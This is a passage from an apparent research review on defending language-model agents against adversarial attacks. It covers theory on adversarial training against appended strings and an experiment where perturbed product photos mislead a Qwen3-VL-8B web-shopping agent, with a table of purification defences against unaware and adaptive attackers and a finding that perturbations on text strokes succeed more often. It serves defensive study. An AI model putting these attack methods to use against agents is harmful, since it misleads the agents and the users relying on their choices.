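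Some theory already uses limits of this kind. *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* describes a 2025 result in which training against added strings protects against strings whose length grows with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would cover attacks four times as long. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies why training against attacks on embeddings should help against changes to the actual input. It uses a greatly simplified model and an attacker who may alter only the last M examples in the prompt. Both results concern added or altered material of limited length, which leaves out most of what Li and colleagues' testers did.

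### Cleaning images for web agents

Many agents also look at screenshots, which makes norm-bounded gradient attacks possible again. In *Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification*, Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested an agent built on the open model Qwen3-VL-8B that had to pick a requested product from five on a web-shop page. The attacker could change each pixel value in the photo of one wrong product by up to 64/255, eight times the usual limit. Such changes are visible, but two people could still identify the products as well as before.

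Lin and colleagues tested the agent against attackers who knew its model but not the cleaning step, and against attackers who optimised through the cleaning step on the same page used in the test. The table gives the share of 60 pages on which the agent still chose correctly.

| Cleaning step | Loss of accuracy without attack | Attacker unaware of it | Adaptive attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | 3.0 points | 40.0% | 8.3% |
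| Added noise | 3.4 points | 39.6% | 12.1% |
| Diffusion purifier | 3.0 points | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| Diffusion purifier with stronger noise | 5.3 points | 89.2% | 80.8% |

JPEG compression and noise fail much as they did for classifiers in 2018. The purifiers look far better, but Lin and colleagues call their figures under adaptive attack upper bounds. The attack ran for 60 steps and averaged over two noise draws per step, far fewer steps and draws than Lee and Kim used against DiffPure. However, a real seller would rarely know the exact page where the photo will appear.

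Purifiers designed for classifiers can also damage text that an agent needs to read. Diffusion purifiers usually shrink the image to 256 by 256 pixels, which lowered accuracy on questions about text in photographs by 35.7 points. Cleaning the image at full size in overlapping tiles, and voting over twenty runs, lowered it by only 4.0 points. The concentration of information in the text also helps the attacker. With changes of up to 8/255 on an undefended model, attacks confined to the strokes of the text succeeded on 64% of images, compared with 5% for attacks on an equal area elsewhere.
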